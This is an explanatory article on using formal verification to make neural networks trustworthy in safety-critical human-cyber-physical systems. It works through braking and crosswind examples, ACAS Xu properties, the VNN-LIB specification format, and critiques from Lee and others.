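# Formal verification as a basis for trustworthy neural networks in safety- and security-critical human-cyber-physical systems

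## Human-cyber-physical systems, neural networks and formal verification

In a human-cyber-physical system (HCPS), people, software and physical processes act on one another. Examples include a partly automated car with its driver and a chemical plant with its operators. Engineers increasingly build such systems with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, or a model of a larger system, meets a precisely stated requirement. In their introduction to a special issue of *Formal Aspects of Computing*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) described HCPS as safety- and security-critical. They wrote that the neural networks in these systems must be interpretable, transferable, verifiable, controllable and composable, and that researchers in both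 AI and formal methods expected formal models and verification techniques to be a basis for achieving these properties.

### People, software and physics

In *Human-cyber-physical systems*, Liu and Wang (2020) trace the older term "cyber-physical system" to Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation, who used it in 2006 for the integration of computation with physical processes. Such a system runs in a loop. Sensors measure a mechanical, electrical or chemical process, and a network carries the data to computers. The computers compute commands for actuators such as motors, valves and brakes, which change the process, and the sensors then measure the changed process. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into perception, communication, computation, control and actuation, and point out that uncertainty in one layer spreads to the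 next. They count learning components among the newer sources of uncertainty, because the training data may be poor or the world may come to differ from it.

Early designers of cyber-physical systems wanted more autonomy and less human involvement, and Liu and Wang write that human behaviour was not a concern at first. It became one as the systems grew and people and machines had to hand control back and forth. Liu and Wang describe this switching as a potential cause of accidents like the two Boeing MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019.

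Researchers still disagree about what the "human" in an HCPS is. Some treat people as another kind of physical entity for the software to coordinate. Others connect models of human psychology to models of the machine, and a third group takes "human" to mean whole social networks. For verification, the most important person is usually an operator. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that rely on a person for key decisions during operation ("human-in-the-loop") from systems that run by themselves under a supervisor who can take control ("human-on-the-loop").

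Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example of a human-cyber-physical system. According to Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*, the driver chooses a cruising speed and a following distance. A sensor at the front of the car measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the software accelerates or applies limited braking to keep the chosen gap. The effect of these commands depends on the physics of the vehicles' motion. The gap shrinks at a rate equal to the car's speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead, and a car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

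Adaptive cruise control leaves more to the driver than its name suggests. Transport Canada warns that the driver may need to brake when the vehicle ahead brakes sharply or a slower one cuts in, and that the system may not respond to stopped vehicles. Mopar's *Cruise Control Systems*, a carmaker's manual, states that adaptive cruise control is "not a safety system". A proof about the software alone would therefore not cover stopped vehicles. To cover them, the proof would have to include the assumption that the driver brakes in time.

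The parts are also hard to describe in the same terms. Engineers use differential equations to describe physical states, which change continuously, whereas software runs in discrete steps with clocks that only approximate real time. Liu and Wang regard this mismatch as a serious obstacle even before considering people, who add their own uncertainty.

### A neural network is a function

Numbers go into a neural network and numbers come out. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from one of the smallest networks possible:

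$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 2x + 1)$$

It has two steps. The first multiplies the input by a constant, called a weight, and adds another constant. The second, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Larger networks repeat these steps in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes $\max(0, Wx + b)$, where $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of added constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The result becomes the input of the next layer. Without the ReLU, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network with ReLUs can approximate any continuous function.

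Training sets the weights. Suppose a network has to turn the gap $d$ to the car ahead, in metres, into a braking rate, and at some point in training it computes $0.2 \times \max(0, 40 - d)$. At a gap of 25 metres it gives 3 metres per second squared, while a recorded example from a good driver gives 4. The training program measures the error, commonly as the squared difference (here 1), and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For the weight 0.2 the slope is $2 \times (3-4) \times 15 = -30$, so raising the weight slightly reduces the error. A step of one thousandth of the slope moves the weight to 0.23 and the output to 3.45. The program does the same for every weight, one example after another. Nobody writes a rule about when to brake, and the process does not constrain what the network does at gaps far from any example.

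### Perception and control

Neural networks do two jobs in an HCPS. Perception turns sensor data into a description, for instance a camera image into "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Control turns a description of the system's state into an action, for instance a gap and two speeds into a braking command. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) follow information from the sensors through neural perception and planning to physical action. They warn that information can disappear or change at each boundary between these stages, so a good benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

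The two jobs differ greatly in how easy it is to prove something about them. A perception network has a very large input. Even the small images of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, have 784 pixels each. There is also no mathematical definition of a cat or a pedestrian to check the network's answer against, which, as Albarghouthi remarks, is why we use learning for such tasks.

Control networks are often smaller, and an engineer can name each input. The field's standard example is a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Its inputs are the speeds of the two aircraft, two angles, the distance between them and the previous action. It scores five options (left, right, strong left, strong right or nothing), and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The network replaces a very large table of rules and takes up much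 less space. An expert in collision avoidance can say which combinations of inputs and outputs would be wrong.

Some designs use one network for both jobs. NVIDIA's end-to-end self-driving architecture, for example, computes steering angles directly from camera images, so there is no intermediate description to check. Huihui Wu and colleagues examined these steering angles in the special issue that Chen and colleagues edited.

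### Proof and testing

Proofs about programs are almost as old as programs. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. According to Albarghouthi, Turing proved a fact about each instruction and then combined these facts, and people still prove programs correct in much the same way. Formal methods became a separate field later, and Liu, Bowen and colleagues (2020), in *Software Abstractions and Human-Cyber-Physical Systems Architecture Modelling*, connect its beginnings with a 1968 NATO conference on the "software crisis" of late, cancelled and unreliable projects. After the conference, some participants, including Edsger Dijkstra, began to look for programs with a mathematical proof of correctness.

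A verification needs a model of the system, a specification of what the system must do, and a proof that the model meets the specification in every case covered. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use an example small enough to show all of this at once, a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Time advances in steps. At each step the wind $w$ changes by an amount $\delta$, and the car's sideways position $p$ changes by its sideways velocity $v$ plus the wind. A sensor gives a reading $s$, which is the position plus an error $\varepsilon$. The controller $f$ then corrects the velocity, using the new reading and the one before it. With a dash for the value one step later, the model is

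$$w' = w + \delta', \qquad p' = p + v + w', \qquad s' = p' + \varepsilon', \qquad v' = v + f(s', s)$$

The specification is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25.

Daggitt and colleagues use a neural network for $f$. A hand-written formula, $f(s', s) = s - 2s'$, makes the proof much shorter. Put the formula into the model, work out the position after one further step, and nearly everything cancels:

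$$p'' = \delta'' + \varepsilon - 2\varepsilon'$$

The right-hand side never exceeds $1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75$ in either direction. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air, therefore always stays within 1.75 units of the middle, so any road that extends further than that on both sides is wide enough.

No number of simulated drives could establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences of gusts and sensor errors. The wind in the model may also rise by 1 at every step without limit, so after a thousand steps it can be stronger than anything in a test of a hundred steps. The algebra covers all these cases, but only within the model. If the sensor error is 0.5, the bound grows to 2.5, and if the road bends or a tyre bursts, there is no bound.

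Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the results. Dijkstra remarked that it can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds a qualification that Dijkstra himself made, that when a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them is a proof. This is impractical for images, because even if each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images.

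In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for testing these systems in simulation. Testing an unfinished system in the real world, such as a vehicle on a road, can hurt someone, and the systems are often too complex for formal verification. Formal verification can handle more complex systems now than in 2020, but in October 2026 Zheng and colleagues still reported severe problems of scale and specification in applying it directly to large models.

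Testing remains useful even where a proof is possible. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2014) pair Dijkstra's remark with one by Donald Knuth, who warned readers in 1977 about some of his code, saying he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". A test drive uses the actual tyres and sensor, so it can reveal that the model was wrong.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Hand algebra does not stretch to a network with thousands of weights, so researchers write verifiers, programs that take a network and a specification and search for a proof. The alternative to a proof is a counterexample, an input that the specification covers and for which the output breaks it. How much an answer is worth depends on the verifier, and a program of two lines is enough to show why:

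```
y ← 2x + 1
r ← y − x
```

Let $x$ be any number from 0 to 1. The program computes $x + 1$, so $r$ lies between 1 and 2.

The specification that $r$ never exceeds 1.9 is false, and $x = 0.95$ is a counterexample, because $r$ is then 1.95. Suppose a verifier tests only the ten values 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, finds no violation, and reports the specification as proved. A sound verifier never reports a false specification as proved, so this one is unsound.

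The next specification, that $r$ never exceeds 2, is true. A second verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, $y$ lies between 1 and 3, and subtracting the range of $x$ from that of $y$ puts $r$ between 0 and 3. Each step is correct, but the calculation ignores that both lines use the same $x$. An upper limit of 3 does not prove that $r$ never exceeds 2, so the verifier can only answer "unknown". It is sound, because the true values always lie inside its ranges, but it is not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. One that substitutes the first line into the second and obtains $r = x + 1$ would settle both specifications immediately.

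*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains soundness and completeness in terms of two kinds of mistake. A sound verifier never accepts a network in which the forbidden event can happen, and a complete one raises no false alarms. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly stricter definition of soundness, which also requires every counterexample to be genuine. For a car or an aircraft, a missed violation is far more serious than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes engineering time and may lead engineers to reject a good network, while a missed violation allows an unsafe network to be certified and put into use. An incomplete verifier can therefore still be useful, and Daggitt and colleagues describe a family of tools that give up completeness to handle larger networks.

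### Safety and security

Safety is about preventing accidental harm, and security is about preventing harm by an attacker. Liu and Wang list them as separate requirements. They place safety under reliability, along with fault tolerance and timely response, and define security as protection against malicious attacks, information leaks and loss of privacy.

A system can need both safety and security, because the same weakness can cause failure by accident or be exploited deliberately. Albarghouthi gives the example of a stop sign that an autonomous vehicle can miss after slight vandalism. The camera image is the same whether or not the vandal intended a crash. Engineers have established methods for both safety and security in ordinary software, including encryption, access control, fault detection and recovery. Liu and Wang wrote in 2020 that it was entirely unknown how to use these methods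 for people and deep neural networks.

An attacker also changes what counts as good evidence. When guarding against accidents, an engineer may tolerate a wrong output if the input that causes it is rare enough. An attacker can search for that input and supply it every time, so a proof over a whole range of inputs is worth much more than a high score on a sample. But an attacker can also supply inputs outside that range, which the proof does not cover. The crosswind proof, for example, assumes a sensor error of at most 0.25, and someone who feeds the sensor false readings can make the error larger than that.

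## Five properties demanded of learning components

### The 2021 editorial

The list of properties takes up one sentence of the two-page editorial by Xiaoping Chen, Zhiming Liu, Ji Wang and Jim Woodcock, three computer scientists in China and one at York in England. They invited papers from the speakers at two workshops in Chongqing and Shanghai in late 2019, and published six of the seven manuscripts they received.

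Three of the six papers check neural networks or make them safe. One is the study of steering angles. In the other two, Pengfei Yang and colleagues improved proofs of robustness by passing symbolic expressions through a network's layers, and Hengjun Zhao and colleagues trained a controller together with a second network that certifies its safety. The remaining three papers mostly apply learning to formal modelling and analysis, for instance by sorting requirements written in ordinary language or inferring equations of motion from recorded trajectories. Going by the editors' summaries, none of the six is mainly about interpretability or transfer.

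The editors do not define the five properties, nor do they give reasons for expecting formal methods to supply them.

Liu and Wang, two of the four editors, had published a similar list a year earlier, in 2020. They wrote that the trustworthiness of deep neural networks could not yet be defined, and that engineers faced significant challenges in "verifying, controlling, composing, and reusing" them. Earlier research had been narrower. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) started from 950 papers and selected 83, published between 2011 and 2018. They sorted the approaches into five themes, which were robustness, resilience to failures, completeness of tests, safety properties and interpretability, and did not include transfer or composition.

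The working definitions that follow come from aviation regulators, standards and software engineering, since the editorial has none.

### Interpretable

A network is interpretable to the extent that people can understand how it arrives at its outputs, a property the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls explainability. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA distinguishes what developers and certifiers need to trace and justify a model's behaviour from what a pilot needs to interpret its output during a flight.

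In conventional aircraft software, developers get this understanding from traceability. They break each requirement down into smaller ones until each corresponds to a few lines of code. A reviewer can then trace any line back to the requirement it serves.

A network's code only multiplies, adds and takes maxima, whatever the network's job is. The behaviour is in the weights. Training may have moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.23 because this reduced an error, but no requirement specifies 0.23. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk from the aerospace company Collins, called traceability objectives "irrelevant" because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that anyone can trace to a requirement. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) had located the problem earlier in the process, because engineers typically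 cannot break requirements down to that level of detail for tasks that need a network. It still proposed substitutes for the missing links.

Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a network for detecting other aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon resembles the triangular shape of a cone. Explainability methods can reveal such a link, but reading the code could not, because no line of it referred to triangles.

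### Verifiable

A component is verifiable if someone can establish whether it meets its specification, either by proof or by tests of known thoroughness. For conventional software, engineers measure thoroughness by structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that the tests have exercised. NASA's software engineering handbook requires complete coverage of a demanding kind, modified condition/decision coverage, for safety-critical code. Take the line

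```
if gap < 10 and speed > 5 then brake
```

The tester needs one case in which both conditions hold, one in which only the first fails, and one in which only the second fails. These three cases show that each condition affects the outcome by itself. Coverage also helps find code that should not be there. If tests derived from the requirements never reach some line, either a requirement is missing or the line does something nobody asked for.

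Every input to a network runs through the same arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Cofer concluded that coverage can no longer reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient training data. Researchers have proposed network-specific measures, such as the share of neurons activated by at least one test, but a few inputs from the training set can bring this share to 100% as well.

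Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev used the Marabou verifier to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as it should. But when an intruder was approaching and already at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away. A test suite with perfect structural coverage could easily have missed this behaviour.

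### Transferable

A component is transferable if engineers can move it to other hardware, another vehicle or another environment and know which of its established properties still hold. Conventional software comes with stated conditions for reuse. Neural networks are harder to transfer, even when the task stays the same, because engineers train them with high-performance tools and then run them on much more limited onboard computers. EASA (2021), reporting on its joint project with the startup Daedalean, made it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees carry over from development to operation.

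Determining the conditions under which a learning component can be reused is a deeper problem, because an engineer may not know what assumptions it depends on. In their survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out that a learning system's assumptions are embedded in its architecture and training data.

Take the earlier braking network, $0.2 \times \max(0, 40 - d)$, in a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second. Braking starts at a gap of 40 metres. If $x$ is the distance travelled since then, the car slows at a rate of $0.2x$, and its speed $v$ satisfies

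$$v^2 = 15^2 - 0.2x^2$$

The car stops after 33.5 metres, 6.5 metres short of the obstacle. If a loaded van uses the same network weights but its brakes deliver only half the commanded rate, the 0.2 becomes 0.1, and the van hits the obstacle after 40 metres at 8 metres per second (29 kilometres per hour).

A hand-written formula would also have crashed the van, but whoever wrote it would have had to think about brakes and could have recorded the braking rate they assumed. The network's assumption may exist only as a pattern in the recorded drives.

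### Controllable

Controllability means that a person or another program can stop the component, limit it or take over from it. An international specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, has covered the subject since 2024. In conventional software, engineers can provide this control by adding a rule, such as one that switches off the cruise control when the driver presses the brake pedal. They can also change one rule without changing the others.

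A neural network has no separate rules to edit. Changing any part of its behaviour usually means retraining the whole network on new data, according to *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), an overview of one laboratory's work on modular networks. Retraining may also change behaviour that was fine before. Designers who want a reliable override therefore usually put it outside the network, in software that limits or replaces the network's commands.

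In October 2023 another accident in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, but the pedestrian ended up underneath. It then tried to pull out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, so the manoeuvre was not an obvious defect, but there was no driver to veto it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled its driverless vehicles.

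### Composable

A component is composable if engineers can work out properties of the whole system from what they know about its parts. Liu and Wang wanted to achieve this with interface contracts, which specify what a subsystem assumes about its environment and what it guarantees if the assumption is true. Engineers need to know only the contract to integrate the subsystem, and they can later replace it with a better one that meets the same contract.

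Networks usually come with a test score instead. The proof about the car in a crosswind assumed that the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Suppose the sensor is a camera with a neural network, and tests show that 99% of its readings are that accurate. That may be an excellent score for machine learning, but it does not meet the contract. At ten readings per second, the assumption fails about once every ten seconds, and the proof does not cover what the car does next.

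Composition can also take place inside a network. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* comes from a laboratory that since 2020 has split classification networks into one module per class. Engineers can reuse and exchange these modules without retraining, and the accuracy matches that of the original network. This makes the functions composable but does not by itself give any module a guarantee. Even good contracts may be incomplete. Liu and Wang warned that some behaviour of a large system emerges only from the interaction of its parts, and they knew of no general method for specifying or verifying it.

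### How the properties depend on each other and conflict

Composability depends heavily on verifiability, because a contract for a network is of little use unless someone can verify its guarantee. Transfer requires engineers to know which assumptions the old evidence depends on, which is partly a question of interpretation. Human control also requires interpretability, because operators can hardly take over at the right moment if they don't know what the network is doing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, operational explainability is especially critical where people remain in or on the loop.

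The properties can also conflict. A small network is easier to verify than a large one but may fit the data less well. Cofer recommended beginning with networks that take a few numerical inputs with known limits, and no images. He added that such applications do not need machine learning, because conventional alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. Networks are strong at perception, but they are also hardest to verify there.

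One technique on Cofer's list is an extreme case of this trade-off. For some simple systems, engineers can round every input to one that was in the training data. The network then never receives an unfamiliar input, and engineers can check its outputs one by one. But this gives up generalisation, which is much of the reason for training a network.

Adaptation causes a further conflict because developers often fine-tune a large pre-trained network, which means continuing its training on data for a specific task. Ullrich and colleagues point out that this changes the weights and makes all earlier proofs and validations obsolete. They also criticize cars that keep learning on the road, because a car's safety would then depend on how its owner had used it. They prefer regular updates by the developer, comparable to periodic vehicle inspections. They also see composition as something that reduces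 performance, since training the whole chain from sensors to actions together has given better results than training its parts separately, particularly in designs that keep some modules.

### The argument for formal methods

The editors left the argument for their claim unstated, but it is not hard to reconstruct:

1. A system that can kill people needs evidence about situations that nobody has tested.
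2. For conventional software, much of this evidence comes from traceability and structural coverage, which lose most of their value for networks.
3. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so a claim about all its outputs over a range of inputs is a mathematical claim, which someone may be able to prove.
4. Formal methods offer languages for stating such claims, programs for proving them, and rules for combining proofs about parts into proofs about a system.
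5. Formal models and verification techniques are therefore a basis for making learning components trustworthy.

The third premise holds for networks that have finished training. Zhang and Li also note that a network trained before use acts deterministically afterwards, so static verification may be possible, whereas a network that keeps learning in operation needs verification while it runs.

The fourth premise is weaker because someone has to state a claim before anyone can prove it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged difficulties in formulating specifications and a lack of effective automation in industrial projects. The argument also supports some of the five properties better than others. It applies most directly to verifiability, and to composability through contracts. It can help with transfer if a proof lists its assumptions, since engineers can recheck them in the new setting. It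 does much less for interpretability, since a proof that the braking rate never exceeds 8 metres per second squared does not explain why the car braked.

Aviation engineers have tended to treat formal methods as one basis for trust among several. EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated them in a joint project as one part of assuring the learning process. According to Cofer, the team tried them on a network that estimates how long a piece of equipment will last. Among other properties, they checked monotonicity, meaning that the output only ever moves in one direction as a given input rises. At NASA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) included formal methods in a long list of evidence in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, alongside data quality and measured model performance. They asked for traceability only "where applicable" and left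 open how much evidence would be sufficient.

### Certainty or intelligence

Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, a prominent researcher on cyber-physical systems, thinks the whole project may rest on incompatible goals. The full title of his paper *Certainty or Intelligence* (Lee, 2024) includes the instruction to pick one. He says that designers of autonomous systems want proof that only safe behaviour is possible, but also want the system to adapt to circumstances it has never met.

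His simplest argument uses Bayes' law, the rule for updating a probability after an observation. Let $S$ be the statement that the car will stay in its lane and $O$ an observation of how it drove:

$$P(S \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(O)}$$

If we are certain of $S$, then $P(S) = 1$ and $P(O \mid S) = P(O)$, so the right-hand side is 1 whatever we observe. Someone who is certain cannot learn, and Lee considers learning essential to intelligence.

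The derivation is correct, but it does not describe what a proof about a physical system establishes. The crosswind proof shows only that the car stays on the road if the assumptions $A$ about wind and sensor are true. An engineer can be certain of this conditional and still give $A$ a probability of 0.99. If the car then leaves the road, the engineer learns that an assumption was false. Bayes' law lowers the probability of $A$ to 0 because the engineer is certain that the car could not have left the road under $A$.

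Lee has other arguments that are harder to answer. He accepts that a computer can follow proofs far too long for people, but argues that such proofs "can only provide confidence in a model, not in a system". He also saw no promise that formal methods would scale to deep neural networks, and he has questioned whether logic is the right foundation. In a talk abstract reproduced in ISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* (2024), he suggested that logic and mathematics may be products of intelligence, and that the certainty they give cannot be about systems that exhibit intelligence. In the abstract for a later talk, in Mälardalen University's *Workshop on Trustworthy AI-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), he wrote only that certainty and intelligence "may be" incompatible, and asked how to get the advantages of intelligence at acceptable risk.

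Ullrich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about automated vehicles without a philosophical argument. Today's driving systems combine several kinds of large network, whose behaviour depends on both their training data and the data they encounter in use. Ullrich and colleagues write that formal proofs of safety for such systems "cannot be expected at this stage". They also doubt that a general proof is a sensible goal, because engineers use these networks for relationships too complex to write down, which makes a complete formal account of them seem contradictory.

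The survey proposes data-driven assurance, in which developers explore how the system behaves, at first in simulation, and check whether the data it meets in operation still resemble the training data. If not, they either narrow the conditions of use or change the system. The method works for any architecture, which is an advantage when architectures change every few years. But it relies on samples, so it has the same weakness as testing. The survey describes the approach as broad and still in need of refinement.

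### Proving less

One can accept most of this and still want proofs, because Ullrich and colleagues only rule out, for now, a proof that a complex driving system is safe. A verifier settled a much smaller claim, that a particular aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres. Learning that the related claim about approaching intruders was false was at least as useful.

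Other researchers have taken a similar approach. At the conference where Lee spoke in 2024, Thomas Henzinger of IST Austria advocated training a controller together with a certificate, a second network meant to show that the controller has one desired property, such as never entering a dangerous state. Formal tools then check the certificate. At the Mälardalen workshop, Claire Pagetti of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA announced promising verification results for object-detection networks, which have far more inputs than the handful Cofer had recommended starting with.

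Lee's suggestions for living with the dilemma are compatible with this. One is to limit the actions an AI system can take, as some aircraft limit what a pilot can do. Much of what must be proved then concerns the limits rather than the network. Another is to treat a perception network as a noisy sensor, since engineers are used to those. The crosswind proof already does this, although someone still has to show that the network's error stays within the assumed bound.

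Correctness remains difficult to prove for perception. A verifier may be able to prove that no slight change in brightness alters a network's answer for a particular image, but without a definition of a pedestrian, it cannot prove that the original answer was right.

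## Stating what a neural network must do

A verifier proves only the statement someone gives it. Suppose a network should calculate a braking rate from the gap to the car ahead, but was trained so badly that it always outputs 0. A verifier could prove that this network never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, that no sensor error changes its output, and that it never brakes less as the gap shrinks. Engineers might reasonably ask for any of these properties, but a car controlled by this network would still drive into the vehicle in front.

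Most specifications for neural networks have the form

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y$$

where $f$ is the network, $X$ is the set of inputs that the specification covers, and $Y$ is the set of allowed outputs. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, call the conditions on inputs and outputs preconditions and postconditions.

To rule out the network that never brakes, let $X$ be all gaps from 0 to 25 metres and $Y$ all braking rates of at least 3. The earlier braking network, $0.2 \times \max(0, 40 - d)$, meets this specification because it gives exactly 3 at 25 metres and more at any smaller gap. The network that always gives 0 violates it at every gap in $X$.

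A smaller $X$ or a larger $Y$ makes the proof easier and less useful. If an engineer mistakenly swaps the two limits, requiring the gap to be above 25 and below 0, $X$ is empty and every network passes.

### Robustness, rules and comparisons

Local robustness means that small changes to one given input $\hat{x}$ have only small effects. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

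$$\text{for all } x:\quad \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x) - f(\hat{x})\| \le \delta$$

The double bars denote distance, usually measured as the largest difference in any single entry. At a gap of 25 metres, the braking network is robust with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, since a sensor error of up to 1 metre changes the braking rate by at most 0.2. For a classifier, the second half of the formula instead requires the class to stay the same.

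A functional rule uses knowledge of the task. The collision-avoidance network described earlier is one of 45 that engineers trained for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft whose original table took up more than 2 gigabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

| Input | Condition |
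|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees to either side) |
| Intruder's heading relative to one's own | at least 3.10 radians (almost opposite) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

These conditions define $X$. The option with the lowest score becomes the network's advice, so $Y$ contains all outputs in which some other option scores lower than "clear of conflict", the advice to do nothing. The property applies to 42 of the networks, and Katz and colleagues proved it for all of them.

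Property 3 is also a weak requirement, because it rules out an absurd answer but does not ensure that the aircraft miss each other. At the lowest speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second and are less than a second from meeting. The strongest turn the system can advise is 3 degrees per second, which has little effect in that time.

Even experts can get such rules wrong. Property 2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 also failed, and its counterexample confirmed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which the engineers planned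 to remove by retraining. The verifier found a violation in both cases, but only people who knew the system could decide whether to change the network or the specification.

Some requirements compare two runs. A car should brake at least as hard at a smaller gap as at a larger one:

$$\text{for all } d_1, d_2:\quad d_1 \le d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(d_1) \ge f(d_2)$$

This property, monotonicity, does not fit the general form directly, because no single output can violate it. The usual solution is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network with inputs $d_1$ and $d_2$. Katz and colleagues used this construction for global robustness, which requires similar inputs to give similar outputs throughout the input space. The construction doubled the number of ReLUs and the inputs were no longer restricted to a small region, and they succeeded only on small networks.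 The two networks can also have different weights, so the same construction can show that a retrained or compressed network still behaves almost like the original.

### Writing a property for a verifier

A verifier reads the property from a file. Since 2021, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, has used the VNN-LIB format for properties and the ONNX format for networks.

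Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was little more than a list of inequalities. It had no formal grammar, so developers wrote verifiers that accepted incompatible variants. It had no types, so an engineer could not state whether a property was about exact real numbers or the rounded ones that computers use. Each file could refer to only one network. To state monotonicity, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into a new file, so the verifier checked a different file from the one in use.

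Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, replaced it with a language that has a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query means. They also encoded the standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs, to make sure that its parts are consistent. In the new version, after a line with the version number, monotonicity of the braking network looks like this:

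```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input d1 real [1])
  (declare-output b1 real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input d2 real [1])
  (declare-output b2 real [1]))
(assert (<= d1[0] d2[0]))
(assert (< b1[0] b2[0]))
```

The two declarations introduce two runs of one network, and `equal-to` lets the verifier reuse results from one run when it analyzes the other. The last two lines describe a violation, in which the first gap is no larger than the second but the car brakes less for the first. VNN-LIB files always describe counterexamples, so if the verifier proves that no such pair of gaps exists, the property holds. The type `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding.

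Version 2.0 also allows non-linear arithmetic, which matters for anything that moves. To stop from speed $v$ within a gap $d$, a car needs a braking rate $b$ with

$$2bd \ge v^2$$

This inequality multiplies an output by an input and squares another input. The grammar covers addition, subtraction and multiplication but has no sines or cosines, so engineers who need them must still build them into the network file.

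Verifier developers adopted the new version quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 version and that the tools could handle most of them. Four benchmarks in the second track existed only in 2.0, including one on monotonicity in ACAS Xu and another on non-linear adaptive cruise control.

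ONNX has no formal semantics, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes the convolution operator, a basic step in image networks, in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues worked around this by listing what any network format must define, so a query has an exact meaning only once someone has defined the network format exactly. VNN-LIB files for images are also very long because they list each pixel's limits separately. Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0. Engineers can avoid writing these files by hand by using a higher-level language, such as CAISAR or Vehicle, that generates them.

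### Why perception is hard to specify

None of these formats helps an engineer who cannot write down the property. For a pedestrian detector, $X$ should be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A pedestrian may fill half the image or only twenty pixels, may carry an umbrella or stand behind a parked car, and a poster of a person can produce the same pixels as a person. A formula over pixels that handled all of this correctly would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing such a specification by hand "is no easier than directly programming a solution".

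A rule in ordinary language can be easy to understand but too imprecise to verify. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a driving network "always predicts a RIGHT turn" if the image indicates one. A verifier needs numerical limits in place of "indicates", and the designers had to calculate them by solving an optimisation problem.

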